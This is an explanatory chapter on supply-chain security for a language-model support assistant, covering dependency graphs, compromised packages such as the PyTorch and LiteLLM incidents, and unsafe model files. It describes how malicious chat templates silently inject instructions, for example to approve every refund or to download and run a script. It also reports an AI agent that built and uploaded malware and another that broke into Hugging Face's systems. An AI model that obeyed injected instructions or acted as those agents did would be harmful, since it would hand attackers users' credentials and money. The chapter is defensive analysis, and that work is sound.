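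Even without retrieval, customers may be able to learn what is in the ticket archive, because the model memorises part of its training data and users can indirectly inspect that data by studying the answers. This can happen even if an attacker who broke into the computers that serve the model might not find the archive there, since the company doesn't need to keep it on them. To find such leaks, engineers have to follow the arrows backwards from what the attacker can read to everything upstream of it, because a search downstream from a compromised component won't reveal them. Upstream of an answer are the ticket archive, the public dataset and whatever else the developer used to train the base model.

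A shared package can connect layers that look separate. If the gateway and the training library depend on the same package, its maintainers could alter the weights during training, read every query and change every answer. They could also switch off any filter in the gateway meant to catch a tampered model's answers. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a common case in which companies build their training and serving systems from the same container image, a ready-made bundle of software, so a patch to that image changes both.

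### Agents that find their own dependencies

Engineers can draw all of these leaks in a dependency graph in advance, but an agent may add new edges while it runs. An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses and uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, until it finishes a task. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Taxonomy of Attack Vectors and Defense Strategies for Agentic Supply Chain Runtime* that agents erase the boundary between supplier and consumer. In their example, a travel agent searches the web for a hotel in Berlin, finds a blog that mentions a corporate discount, then downloads and runs a Python library that the blog recommends. The blog's writer has in effect become a software supplier, and no engineer had a chance to check the library. The agent may also publish text that other agents later read and act on.

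Yang and colleagues conclude that the supply chain has become cyclic and impossible to list in advance. Engineers can remove the cycles by giving each version of a web page its own node, as they do for the ticket archive. Unknown suppliers are a harder problem, because engineers cannot write down their assumptions about a library that an agent has not yet found.

Coding agents already choose packages, and they sometimes pick vulnerable or outdated versions. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 dependency changes by agents and people, and found that agents picked versions with already known vulnerabilities in 2.46% of cases. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) gave two agents 60 programming tasks that never mentioned a package, and ran each task three times. In runs where the agent chose the expected package, Claude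 Opus 5.5 requested an outdated version 29% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 39% of the time.

Many dependencies are also hard to see. A skill, which is a reusable bundle of instructions and scripts for agents, may build on other skills. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a dependency graph of 1.43 million skills that also included packages and online services. More than 70% of the packages from PyPI and from npm, the main index for JavaScript, came in through reused skills.

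The best reply to Yang and colleagues is that an agent can install a package only through software that engineers control, so they can put a fixed check there. Sharma and colleagues built a program, YUL, that intercepts the agent's list of packages before the computer saves it and looks up each package in the public index. If a package doesn't exist or the version is old, YUL blocks the change and returns a correction, and the agent tries again. When the agents first asked for an outdated version, 93% of runs with Opus and 96% with DeepSeek ended with the newest one.

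Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, found that agents usually noticed obviously misspelt package names but mostly missed untrustworthy download sources. A fixed check of names, sources and versions before installation closed most of this gap. The same model caught an attack in one agent program but missed it in another, so detection also depends on the software around the model, which belongs to the developer pipeline or comes from a known supplier.

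A company can go further by limiting its agent to packages from an approved list. The agent then chooses among nodes that are already in the supply-chain layer. If it also records the exact version and source of each package, as Jia and colleagues recommend for skills, engineers can add the new edges to the graph.

Evidence from real skills also suggests that much of the risk depends on how engineers build the agent. Li, Guo and colleagues examined all 48,682 skills in a public registry for *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026). Of the skills whose dependencies they could identify, 49.6% relied on a package version with a known vulnerability, but an agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

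The researchers then ran 200 skills that their scans had flagged, using a live agent that read text containing an attacker's instructions. The attack succeeded with 48.5% of the skills, but the attacker's text reached a flaw in the skill itself with only 5.0%. In almost all the successful cases, the agent's own command line ran the attacker's code before the skill started. The agent's developers can prevent this by not passing such text through a command line.

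YUL checks whether a release is the newest, which doesn't show that it is safe. Such a rule would have steered an agent towards the backdoored LiteLLM release while it was the newest. Yang and colleagues also object that an approved list doesn't stop a manipulated agent from misusing an approved tool. For example, an agent allowed to issue refunds can issue false ones without installing anything.

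Ordinary supply-chain tools can also miss changes to the descriptions of an agent's tools. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) points out that such a change alters the agent's behaviour without altering the code or version numbers that supply-chain tools check. The paper proposes consulting supply-chain checks at each request, but its system does not yet do so.

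Agents undo the separation between the layers for code only if engineers let them install packages without a check. Text is harder to control because an agent has to read pages written by strangers to do its work, and anyone who writes one of those pages adds text to the agent's prompt.

### Layers by stage of work

Cesarano and Monperrus sort their layers by stage instead of access. Theirs are data acquisition, training, inference, and a shared substrate that the other three use, which includes container images, build systems, monitoring software and hardware drivers. Every component of the support assistant has a place in both schemes:

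| | Data | Training | Inference | Shared substrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User-facing layer | Conversation log | | User query, answer | |
| Developer pipeline | Ticket archive | Fine-tuned model | | |
| Supply-chain layer | Public dataset, tokenizer and configuration files | Base model, training library, package that the training library needs | Gateway package | |

The last column is empty because the list of eleven components leaves out drivers and container images. The log counts as data because operators may use it for later training. The tokenizer is harder to place because it prepares training data but also runs during inference.

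Grouping components into layers by stage doesn't show who can change them. The data layer contains a public dataset from strangers, an archive that staff control and a log that customers fill. The inference layer contains both a customer's query and the gateway package, although a customer can affect one conversation and the gateway's maintainers can affect all of them. Cesarano and Monperrus separate internal from external infrastructure, but they apply this distinction to computers and services, not to datasets and models.

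Sorting components into layers by access doesn't show when a change takes effect. The training library and the gateway package are both in the supply-chain layer, but only changes to the library require a training run before they can affect the assistant's answers.

The three-layer division also hides how much the stages share. It treats the maker of a graphics driver as one more outside supplier, though both training and inference rely on the driver. In the 48 open-source projects that Cesarano and Monperrus measured, the shared substrate accounted for 51 million of the 82.6 million lines of code.

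Engineers can give each node both a stage label and an access label. When the hub's warning about the public dataset arrives, the stage label shows that training is the work to check first, and the access label shows that they will have to ask an outside publisher what happened.

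## Third-party libraries as dependencies

The support assistant relies on the training library, the package that library needs, and the gateway, all from outside maintainers. Each package exposes the assistant to three risks.

The first is a malicious release, a version containing deliberately harmful code. Usually an attacker has taken over a maintainer's account or the system that publishes the package. That version is the compromised node, and the attacker gains the permissions of the program that loads it. The attacker could read queries and change answers through the gateway, or change training examples and weights through the training library.

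The second is a known flaw that the company leaves unpatched. The flaw is accidental, and an attacker can exploit it only by getting input to the flawed code. The compromised node is then the company's running program. LiteLLM fixed a flaw in version 1.84.0 that could let people without a password reach its gateway's management functions. Many other flaws only let an attacker crash a program.

The third is a library that changes the model's outputs without changing its weights. An attacker who compromises the library gains some control over the answers, and engineers who check the model file will find nothing wrong with it. Even without an attacker, a routine library update can change the outputs.

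### 392 million lines of code

Cesarano and Monperrus chose their stack of 48 open-source projects by first listing the jobs an AI system needs done, such as managing training runs or storing search indexes. A language model suggested projects for each job. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI lab's engineering blog, showed that someone used it in production. They then pinned each project to one version, used package managers to find its dependencies, and counted lines of code, excluding comments, blank lines and generated files.

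The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Following the dependencies of those packages in turn leads to 11,508 packages. These packages add 309 million lines of code to the projects' own 82.6 million, or nearly four lines for every line in the projects that operators chose.

The total covers a representative collection of 48 tools, and few companies would run all of them at once. It is also incomplete, because the researchers listed only direct dependencies for C and C++ projects and left out software that a program calls only while it runs, such as the Linux kernel and graphics drivers.

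The count also doesn't show which code runs or what it can access. A short package that can read the company's cloud passwords may matter more than a million lines that only draw charts.

### Where dependence concentrates

Hu and colleagues searched PyPI and npm for terms related to language models and found 54,393 packages. They used a language model and manual review to narrow these down to 13,486, with 28,704 edges between them. Gateways were the largest of their 14 categories, with 23% of the packages.

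About 99.3% of the packages have fewer than five others that directly depend on them, but a few have many more. The package that connects programs to OpenAI's models has 1,891 direct dependents, pandas (for working with tables of data) has 1,864, and transformers (for loading and running models) has 1,043.

The researchers placed 180 known flaws on the graph and counted the packages at each distance downstream:

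| Distance from the flawed package | Average number of packages | Median | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 8.3 | 3 | 59 |
| Two steps | 142.1 | 5 | 1,043 |
| Three steps | 237.8 | 31 | 580 |

The averages are far above the medians because a few flaws are in packages that many others depend on. One flaw in the transformers library reaches 1,336 packages. The average is therefore a poor guide to how far a new flaw reaches, and an engineer should look up the flawed package's dependents instead.

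These figures are upper limits on the damage, because a downstream package is at risk only if it calls the flawed code. The difference between these limits and the actual damage can be large, as Li and colleagues found for agent skills.

### How long flaws last

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the code published for 52 open-source language models. It found that the code imports 482 packages, for which a vulnerability database listed 890 security flaws. About 60% of the packages appear in only one repository (a project's store of code), while PyTorch, a library for building and training neural networks, appears in more than 40.

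Of the 33 repositories with a file specifying which package versions the project accepts, 25 (75.8%) accepted at least one version with a known flaw. Among requirements for one exact version, 19.8% specified a flawed version, compared with 28.5% of requirements that allow a range. However, the researchers counted a range as flawed if any version in it was, and a package manager usually installs the newest version in the range, which may have no known flaw.

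The web framework Django, the server-management tool Ansible and TensorFlow accounted for 632 of the 890 flaws. These counts depend heavily on how hard people look for flaws and how maintainers report them, so the three packages aren't necessarily the most dangerous. A single TensorFlow release, for example, fixed 117 minor flaws. The researchers found no significant correlation between how many repositories use a package and how many flaws it has.

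Half of the flaws stayed undisclosed for more than 56.2 months after the first affected version came out. An earlier study of Python packages in general found a median of 39 months. Until a flaw was disclosed, a company could not have found it in any public list, however carefully it tracked its dependencies.

A fix is usually available by the time a flaw becomes public. Maintainers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, in a median of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%.

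Projects then have to adopt the fixed version. Only nine of the 52 repositories had accepted any change that dealt with a vulnerability. When they updated a package for this reason, the median delay after the fixed version came out was 11 days, and the longest was 502. The median makes updating look faster than it was because it leaves out the 43 repositories with no such change. Some of these may be old research code that nobody runs any more.

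### Same weights, different output

A model's output depends on both its weights and the software that does the arithmetic. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. In ordinary Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. If two candidate tokens have almost the same score, a difference this small can decide which one the model produces. Every later token depends on that choice, so the rest of the answer may differ too.

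Cesarano and Monperrus point out that inference engines, the programs that run a model for its users, can change numerical results in this way even when the checkpoint stays the same. Engineers also often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer digits to save memory. The quantized model behaves slightly differently but usually keeps the original's name.

An attacker who alters a library can gain substantial control over a model's output. *DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. With a common setting, the image is a fixed function f_θ(z, c) of the noise z and the user's prompt c. The researchers altered the library function that supplies z so that it returned noise of their choice, and left the weights θ unchanged.

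When the attacker knew the prompt in advance, three versions of Stable Diffusion reproduced the attacker's chosen image exactly in all 100 trials. The attacker had much less control without knowing the prompt. Similarity to the chosen image was then 0.22 to 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.07 to 0.11 for ordinary random noise.

You et al. call the attack inherently undetectable. This is fair for checks of the weights, the prompt or a single image, but engineers could compare the installed library with the official release. They could also enter the same prompt twice. Fresh noise should produce two different images, but the simplest form of the attack would produce the same image both times.

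Language models also use random numbers to choose among likely tokens, but an attacker who has compromised the support assistant's gateway doesn't need to exploit them. The gateway carries each answer to the customer, so a malicious version could replace the company's payment page with another. Tests that run the fine-tuned model without the gateway would not detect the change.

Updates without malicious intent can cause problems that are just as hard to notice. In July 2026, two versions of LiteLLM moved the operator's instructions to a different place in some requests sent through Amazon. The models' answers remained correct, but the provider could no longer reuse earlier computations. According to LiteLLM, daily spending doubled or tripled for the customers who reported the problem, and no error message appeared.

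To trace such changes, the company can record with each answer which versions of the model, gateway and inference engine produced it.

### PyTorch's nightly build, December 2022

PyTorch's developers publish a stable version every few months and a "nightly" build every day for people who want the latest changes. In December 2022, the nightly build needed a package called torchtriton, which the developers kept on their own package index. Someone uploaded a malicious package with the same name to PyPI. Package managers that searched both indexes installed the one from PyPI.

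```
false torchtriton on PyPI ──→ PyTorch nightly build ──→ machines that installed it
```

PyTorch's maintainers announced the attack on 31 December. It affected people who had installed the nightly build for Linux with Python's usual package manager between 25 and 30 December. The malicious code collected files and settings from the machine, including login keys, and sent them to the attacker. The maintainers replaced torchtriton with a dependency called pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package under that new name on PyPI, so that nobody could repeat the attack.

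The attacker did not change PyTorch's own code. The manifest correctly listed torchtriton as a dependency, but the name alone did not determine where the package should come from. A dependency graph with one node for "torchtriton" would have merged the real package with the attacker's, so each node needs a source as well as a name and version.

The malicious code ran only when a program imported the package, not when a user installed it, and PyTorch did not import the package by default.

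### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM lets programs call models from many suppliers through a single interface. Comet's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports that it has 95 million downloads a month and names nine projects that directly depend on it, including the agent frameworks CrewAI and DSPy.

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their code before each release. On 19 March, attackers redirected Trivy's version labels to a malicious release that stole passwords and keys, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got the credentials for publishing LiteLLM this way, according to their *Security Update* (2026).

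```
Trivy ──→ LiteLLM's publishing account ──→ LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8
    ──→ agent frameworks ──→ machines that installed them
```

The attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI on 24 March. These searched for cloud passwords, login keys and database passwords and sent them to the attackers. PyPI blocked the versions after about 40 minutes. One programmer had noticed the attack because a mistake in the malicious code made it keep starting copies of itself until his computer ran out of memory.

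An ordinary package graph would not show LiteLLM's dependence on Trivy. LiteLLM's developers run Trivy, but people who install LiteLLM do not need it, so the package manifest has no need to list it. Engineers could have used a package graph to find the frameworks and users downstream of LiteLLM, but not to identify the upstream risk from Trivy.

Cesarano and Monperrus write that in the March attack, a compromised release system produced validly signed packages. According to LiteLLM, however, the attackers bypassed the release system and uploaded the packages directly. Cesarano and Monperrus's description does fit what happened in October.

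### LiteLLM, October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers built a new release system with isolated environments and stricter checks. On 21 October, that system "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that LiteLLM's staff accidentally published in May. The key gave access to a platform where the developers ran AI agents. Staff quickly removed the file containing the key but did not cancel the key itself. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives the timeline. The tokens in its title are digital keys that let a program act for someone's account on GitHub, where the developers keep their code.

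| Edge | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Agent platform → code on GitHub | On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to enter the platform. It held a token from the account that owned all of the organisation's code, with no limits on its use. |
| Code on GitHub → release system | The attacker used that token to steal two engineers' tokens. On 21 October, they pointed the release system at a lookalike copy of the code. |
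| Engineers' accounts → release system | The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's. |
| Release system → PyPI and container images | The malicious version appeared on PyPI at 11:39 UTC and in container images at 11:46. |
| Package and images → customers' gateways | PyPI blocked the version at 13:23. Several image labels, including "latest", led to malicious images until 14:20. |

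Normally, a special account locked to a device in LiteLLM's office had to approve each release. A few days earlier, the developers had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The components and the links between them stayed the same, but one link became much easier to attack. A graph that showed only which components existed would not have shown this change.

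The malicious code in the LiteLLM release stole credentials and let the attacker run further code. Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, reports that it ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that never used LiteLLM. Engineers can often dismiss a known flaw because their program does not call the flawed function, but installing this release was enough to put a machine at risk.

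An attack on one package may also leave a project that seems closely related unaffected. In May 2026, attackers published a malicious version of the package used to call models from the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM users can call those models too, but LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) explains that its code sends requests directly to Mistral and never imports that package. An engineer who drew an edge between LiteLLM and the package because of the Mistral name would have raised a false alarm.

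### The support assistant's gateway

If the company's gateway package was LiteLLM and an engineer restarted the gateway from the image labelled "latest" at noon UTC on 21 October, the gateway would have started running the malicious version.

The gateway writes the conversation log, so its machine holds a password for the log's storage. With this password, the attacker could read what customers typed. They could also change conversations that the engineers would later copy into the ticket archive, and so influence the next model. If the same password opened the storage for the archive and the checkpoints, the attacker could alter the archive directly or replace the fine-tuned model.

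None of these routes appears in the package graph, which shows the gateway on its own. To include them, the engineers need to add an edge from the gateway to everything it can change with its passwords. They also need to list what it can read, because stolen conversations do harm even if nobody alters them.

The danger continues after the engineers remove the package. If they remove it at 15:00 but don't replace the storage password until a week later, everything that someone could change with that password is suspect for the whole week. LiteLLM's developers had the same problem with their master key, which the attacker used 136 days after its publication.

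### Is this just ordinary software security?

The PyTorch and LiteLLM attacks had little to do with machine learning itself. They relied on confusion over a package name, stolen passwords and a key that nobody had revoked, any of which could also affect an online shop. The usual security defences help against them too.

A lockfile records the exact version of every package a program uses, including transitive dependencies, and often a fingerprint of each file. The package manager then installs those versions until an engineer changes the lockfile. In March, LiteLLM's official container image was unaffected because its developers had similarly pinned its dependencies. In October, customers who had pinned an earlier version of the image were safe, while those who used "latest" were not. Tags that someone can redirect, like those the attackers changed in the Trivy project, do not give this protection.

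Scanners compare installed versions with lists of known flaws, so they can catch the kind of neglect that Liu and colleagues found, but not an undisclosed flaw or a malicious release in its first hour. A scanner is also a dependency and can itself introduce risk, as Trivy did for LiteLLM.

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions it needs. The October attacker got so far because the first stolen token gave access to all of LiteLLM's code. If the support assistant's gateway could only add entries to the log, someone who stole its password could add false conversations but could not read or change existing ones.

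Companies that update quickly are more exposed to malicious releases, but those that update slowly keep known flaws for longer. A reasonable compromise is to wait a week before installing any new version, with exceptions for urgent security fixes. This rule would have kept out the malicious LiteLLM versions, which PyPI blocked within two hours, and the false torchtriton, which was a danger for about five days. It would still work if most companies adopted it, as long as someone examines new releases early. In the October attack, a researcher at a security firm reported the malicious version 27 minutes after it appeared on PyPI.

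The objection is weaker about what a package can reach and how long the effects last. Suppose the company's engineers also use LiteLLM on the training machine to have another model write practice dialogues. The October release would then have run there too, whenever the training program started. Through one package, an attacker could have reached the training data, the weights and the customers' conversations. Separate machines with separate passwords would limit what an attacker could do from each one, but both would still have installed the same malicious version.

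A web shop that discovers a malicious package can remove it, rebuild its programs from clean source code and restore its data from a backup. The support assistant's engineers can do the same for the gateway. But if the package ran during fine-tuning, its effects may remain in the weights after they remove it. They could not find out whether the old model had been altered by retraining with clean software and comparing the weights, because two clean training runs also produce different weights. The safest course is to withdraw that model, go back to a checkpoint from before the package was installed, and examine the suspect model's conversations with customers before training on any of them.

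## Pretrained models as dependencies

Engineers who find that a malicious package ran during fine-tuning have to clean up two things: the machine and the weights. A downloaded model can bring both problems by itself. Its files may run code on the machine that loads them, and its weights may hold behaviour that appears only when someone types a trigger. The support assistant's base model therefore needs two edges in the graph:

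```
base model's files ────→ training machine ──→ everything that machine can change
base model's weights ──→ fine-tuned model ──→ answer
```

Below, the code edge is the arrow from the files to the machine, and the behaviour edge is the arrow from the weights to the fine-tuned model. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists both unsafe model code and tampered weights as weaknesses of the stage at which someone packages a model for others. They need different remedies. Converting the base model to a safer file format removes the code but keeps every weight, so a backdoor in the weights remains.

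### How a model can run code

To load a model, a program turns a file back into tables of weights. For years PyTorch users mostly did this with pickle, Python's general format for saving data. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the data. One kind of instruction makes Python call a named function with given inputs, for example to build a table. An attacker can instead name a function that runs a system command, and Python will call it while loading the file, before the model is used.

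The Safetensors format has no such instructions. The file begins with a list of the tables, their sizes and their positions, and the rest is numbers. Engineers who still have to open pickle files can use PyTorch's restricted mode, which accepts only plain data such as weights. This mode has been the default since version 2.6 and would have blocked the pickle files in one attack that ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes.

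Some models also come with Python files alongside their weights, because the standard libraries don't include their architecture. The transformers library runs these files only if the user enables `trust_remote_code`. It gets the name of the file to run from the model's configuration file and runs it before reading any weights, so storing the weights in safetensors format doesn't stop the code from running.

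Leaving the option off is not a complete defence either. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in July that three flaws in Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it.

A language model reads a conversation as one continuous text. A chat template is a small program that assembles this text from the operator's instructions, the earlier messages and the new query. The serving software runs it before every reply. Many runtimes (programs that run models) run the template in a restricted environment where it cannot reach the operating system. According to ThreatRoundup, some inference servers do not, and a malicious template might run arbitrary code on them.

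Even a restricted template can add sentences to the text the model receives. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, points out that the added text never appears in the chat window. In the support assistant, a template could insert an instruction to approve every refund. The gateway records only the customer's messages and the model's answers, so an engineer reading the conversation log would not find the instruction.

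GGUF, a popular format for running models on one's own computer, can also carry a hidden program. The file's header gives the position of each table of weights, and runtimes read only those positions. An attacker can append a program after the last table, and the model will still load and produce the same outputs. The program does nothing until something else extracts and starts it. The safetensors loader rejects files with such extra data because it requires the listed tables to fill the file exactly.

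| Part of the download | What an attacker can do with it | When it acts | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle checkpoint | Run any code | During loading | Safetensors, or PyTorch's restricted mode |
| Custom Python files | Run any code | During loading, before the weights | Leaving the option off, or reading the files and fixing the exact version |
| Chat template | Add text to the prompt; run code if the environment is unrestricted | Before every reply | A restricted environment stops the code; only a reviewed template stops the text |
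| Data after the last table in a GGUF file | Hide a program | When another program extracts it | Rebuilding the file from its weights |

### Where flagged models turn up

Hugging Face shows its users warnings from outside scanners, but a warning on a model's page doesn't show who depends on the model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, October 2026) is the largest attempt to find out. It starts with the 16,977 models that the security firm Protect AI's database listed as unsafe in January 2026. The database has three categories: models that may run code when someone loads them, as pickle files can; models with unsafe operations that run when the model computes an answer; and models with backdoors, meaning hidden changes to their architecture.

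The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name. On Hugging Face, they used tags to find fine-tuned derivatives and searched Spaces, the applications hosted there, for the models' names.

| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models they found there | What used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories, in 21,313 places |
| Packages built from that code | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly container images |
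| Fine-tuned derivatives | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models with 22,963 downloads |
| Hosted applications | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

More than three quarters of the flagged models do not appear in any public code on GitHub, and very few have known derivatives. As with packages, a few models account for much of the reuse. Ultralytics/YOLO11 has 100 derivatives and three other models have 50, 32 and 24, which together make up about half of the 419 known derivatives.

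The model with 24 derivatives, lxyuan/distilbert-student, classifies the sentiment of a text, for example whether a review is positive. It had more than 655,000 downloads, and the database flags it because its pickle file might run code. Nguyen and colleagues found its name 594 times in 449 repositories, and 82 hosted applications use it. One of the repositories belongs to Activepieces, an automation tool whose developers publish container images built from that code, so someone who installs such an image may never have heard of the model.

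A list of packages would show none of these links, because programmers usually write a model's name as text in their code. To find the links, the researchers had to trace that text through the program. Sometimes it went straight into a function that loads the model. In other cases the programmer first stored it in a variable, passed it through their own function, or made its use depend on a practical condition, such as whether the file was already on the machine. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the file's fingerprint or origin.

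For this part, the researchers studied 1,156 non-test Python files from 817 repositories. They found 553 places where code loads a flagged model in a way that matches the reported danger, such as by passing an unsafe pickle file to a function that can run it. In 272 of these, the programmer called a function that the researchers classed as having no safeguard, and in another 261 the programmer had left out or switched off an available safeguard. The other 20 involved unsafe operations at run time. Separately, the code switched on trust_remote_code in 48 places.

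### What a flag means

Nguyen and colleagues at one point call flagged files "confirmed malicious artifacts", which their evidence doesn't support. A scanner flags a file when it contains something that could be dangerous, and the same instruction in a pickle file may be an attack or an odd but harmless way of saving data. The most frequently referenced flagged model, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is a tiny model from Hugging Face itself that developers use in automated tests. The researchers report no attack through distilbert-student. They acknowledge that the scanner's labels may not reflect all relevant risks and that a model's name in the code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model.

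Some of the 553 places may also be safer than they look. The researchers counted a call to PyTorch's loading function as unsafe if the programmer had not asked for the restricted mode, but PyTorch 2.6 and later use that mode by default. An engineer would have to know which version a project runs to tell whether the call is dangerous, so the risk along the edge from the model to the machine depends on a third component.

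The 419 derivatives are better evidence that people loaded flagged models than that the derivatives are dangerous to load, since only 43 of them are flagged themselves. Of the 24 models derived from distilbert-student, only four use safetensors, and the rest kept the older format. The hub's scanners had not examined most of them, though several did set off warnings. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the flaw may have spread to the derivatives, but fine-tuning doesn't normally copy a pickle file's instructions. The training program loads the original file, which might run an attacker's code, and then writes the new weights to a new file. The new file contains the old instructions only if the attacker's code puts them there or somebody copies the old file.

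The study also misses a lot because the researchers could not see private code, names that a program builds while it runs, or models that people download by hand. The support assistant would not appear in their figures.

### Attacks on people who download models

Researchers have been finding malicious models on Hugging Face for several years. In 2024, the security firm JFrog found about 100 that performed hidden actions when loaded, according to l33tdawg's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). Most seemed to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes later models that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine.

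The attacks of 2026 look more commercial. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports on 31 Hugging Face repositories that the firm Pluto Security traced to seven accounts. The attacker presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known language model, and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If the victim enabled trust_remote_code, a script ran before any model loaded. The most popular repository contained no model. Its script installed a cryptocurrency miner, disguised it as part of Linux and restarted it whenever someone stopped it.

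That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October. Hugging Face's scanners did not flag it because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the attack used new Python code in an ordinary text file. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. The researchers also saw nine machines, probably from one cluster, start mining at the same moment and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

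Other attackers imitate a famous name. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) described a copy of an OpenAI model that had almost the same model card as the original but included a script that downloaded a password-stealing program to Windows machines. The copy reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with some 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in 18 hours. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers are suspected of inflating both numbers to make the repository look trustworthy. Engineers who choose the most popular version of a model may therefore be relying on numbers that an attacker can manipulate.

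JFrog's report of 24 November 2026 describes a fake version of a small Llama model. According to ThreatRoundup, JFrog has high confidence that an AI agent built and uploaded it. The attack used three routes at once: custom Python code, two pickle files, and a chat template that tried to break out of its restricted environment. The code collected passwords and keys from the machine and saved them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A company monitoring its network for connections to unfamiliar addresses would have seen only traffic to a site its engineers use every day.

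The code first ran on the agent's own machine, 14 seconds after the upload, and the agent published its own keys. Five hours later the same account uploaded a second model, which had no weights and therefore no pickle file to scan. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog knows of no real victim.

### Five models in 3.27 million

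Two days after JFrog's report, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious chat templates and hidden programs, and found five malicious models from two accounts. The models had 2,428 downloads in total. This is an upper limit on the number of people affected, although Düzgün's title uses the word "victims". One person may account for several downloads, and ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) explains that loading the files does nothing by itself.

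An account called Mir2k uploaded two of the models with a Windows program appended after the weights. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and mine cryptocurrency. The chat templates were clean at first, but on 26 November the account replaced them with versions that told the model to begin every answer with a particular command. Pasting this command into a Windows terminal would extract the program from the model file and run it. Someone who downloaded the model on 25 November therefore got the program but not the chat template that would lead them to run it.

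An account called timdedid published the other three, which targeted people who let an AI agent control their computer. When a user's message contained the words "What is", the template added a false system instruction to download a script and run it.

Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, found one of the files still available that day on another hub, Ollama, with an identical fingerprint and 173 downloads. A dependency graph that identified models by their Hugging Face address would not have connected the two copies. The Mir2k models also became more dangerous while keeping the same names, and only a graph with a node for each version would show that change.

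### Why the counts differ

Five malicious models and 16,977 flagged ones sound like contradictory findings about the same hub. They are answers to different questions.

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 16,977 | Models that a scanner had listed as possibly dangerous by January 2026 |
| Antipov, on Pluto Security | 31 | One attacker's repositories in September and October 2026 |
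| ThreatRoundup, on JFrog | 13 | All the repositories of one account on 24 November 2026 |
| Düzgün | 5 | Models online on 26 November 2026 with a malicious template or hidden program |

Protect AI's database includes files that could run code, whatever their maker intended. Düzgün counted only models in which somebody had placed an attack, and searched for two methods of attack, neither of which covers a Python script that installs a miner. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, notes that 226,310 of the scanned repositories contained GGUF files, the only format in which the hidden program would have worked.

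A scan of public repositories on one day cannot include those that the hub has already removed, such as JFrog's 13. Only two of those 13 were models meant for victims. Nine were the agent's broken test files, and two were meant to hold stolen data but held none.

The company cannot use five in 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000, as the probability that its own base model is malicious, because engineers don't choose models at random. They look at trending lists and search for well-known names, which is where attackers put their copies. Even an honest developer's model may be unsafe, since someone may take over the developer's account or the hub itself. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its production systems (Underhill, 2026, *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*).

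### How a backdoor gets into the weights

None of these attacks depended on what the model had learned. Düzgün's tool, for example, can rebuild a clean file from a Mir2k model without changing any of its weights. A backdoor on the behaviour edge is in the weights, so it remains in the rebuilt file.

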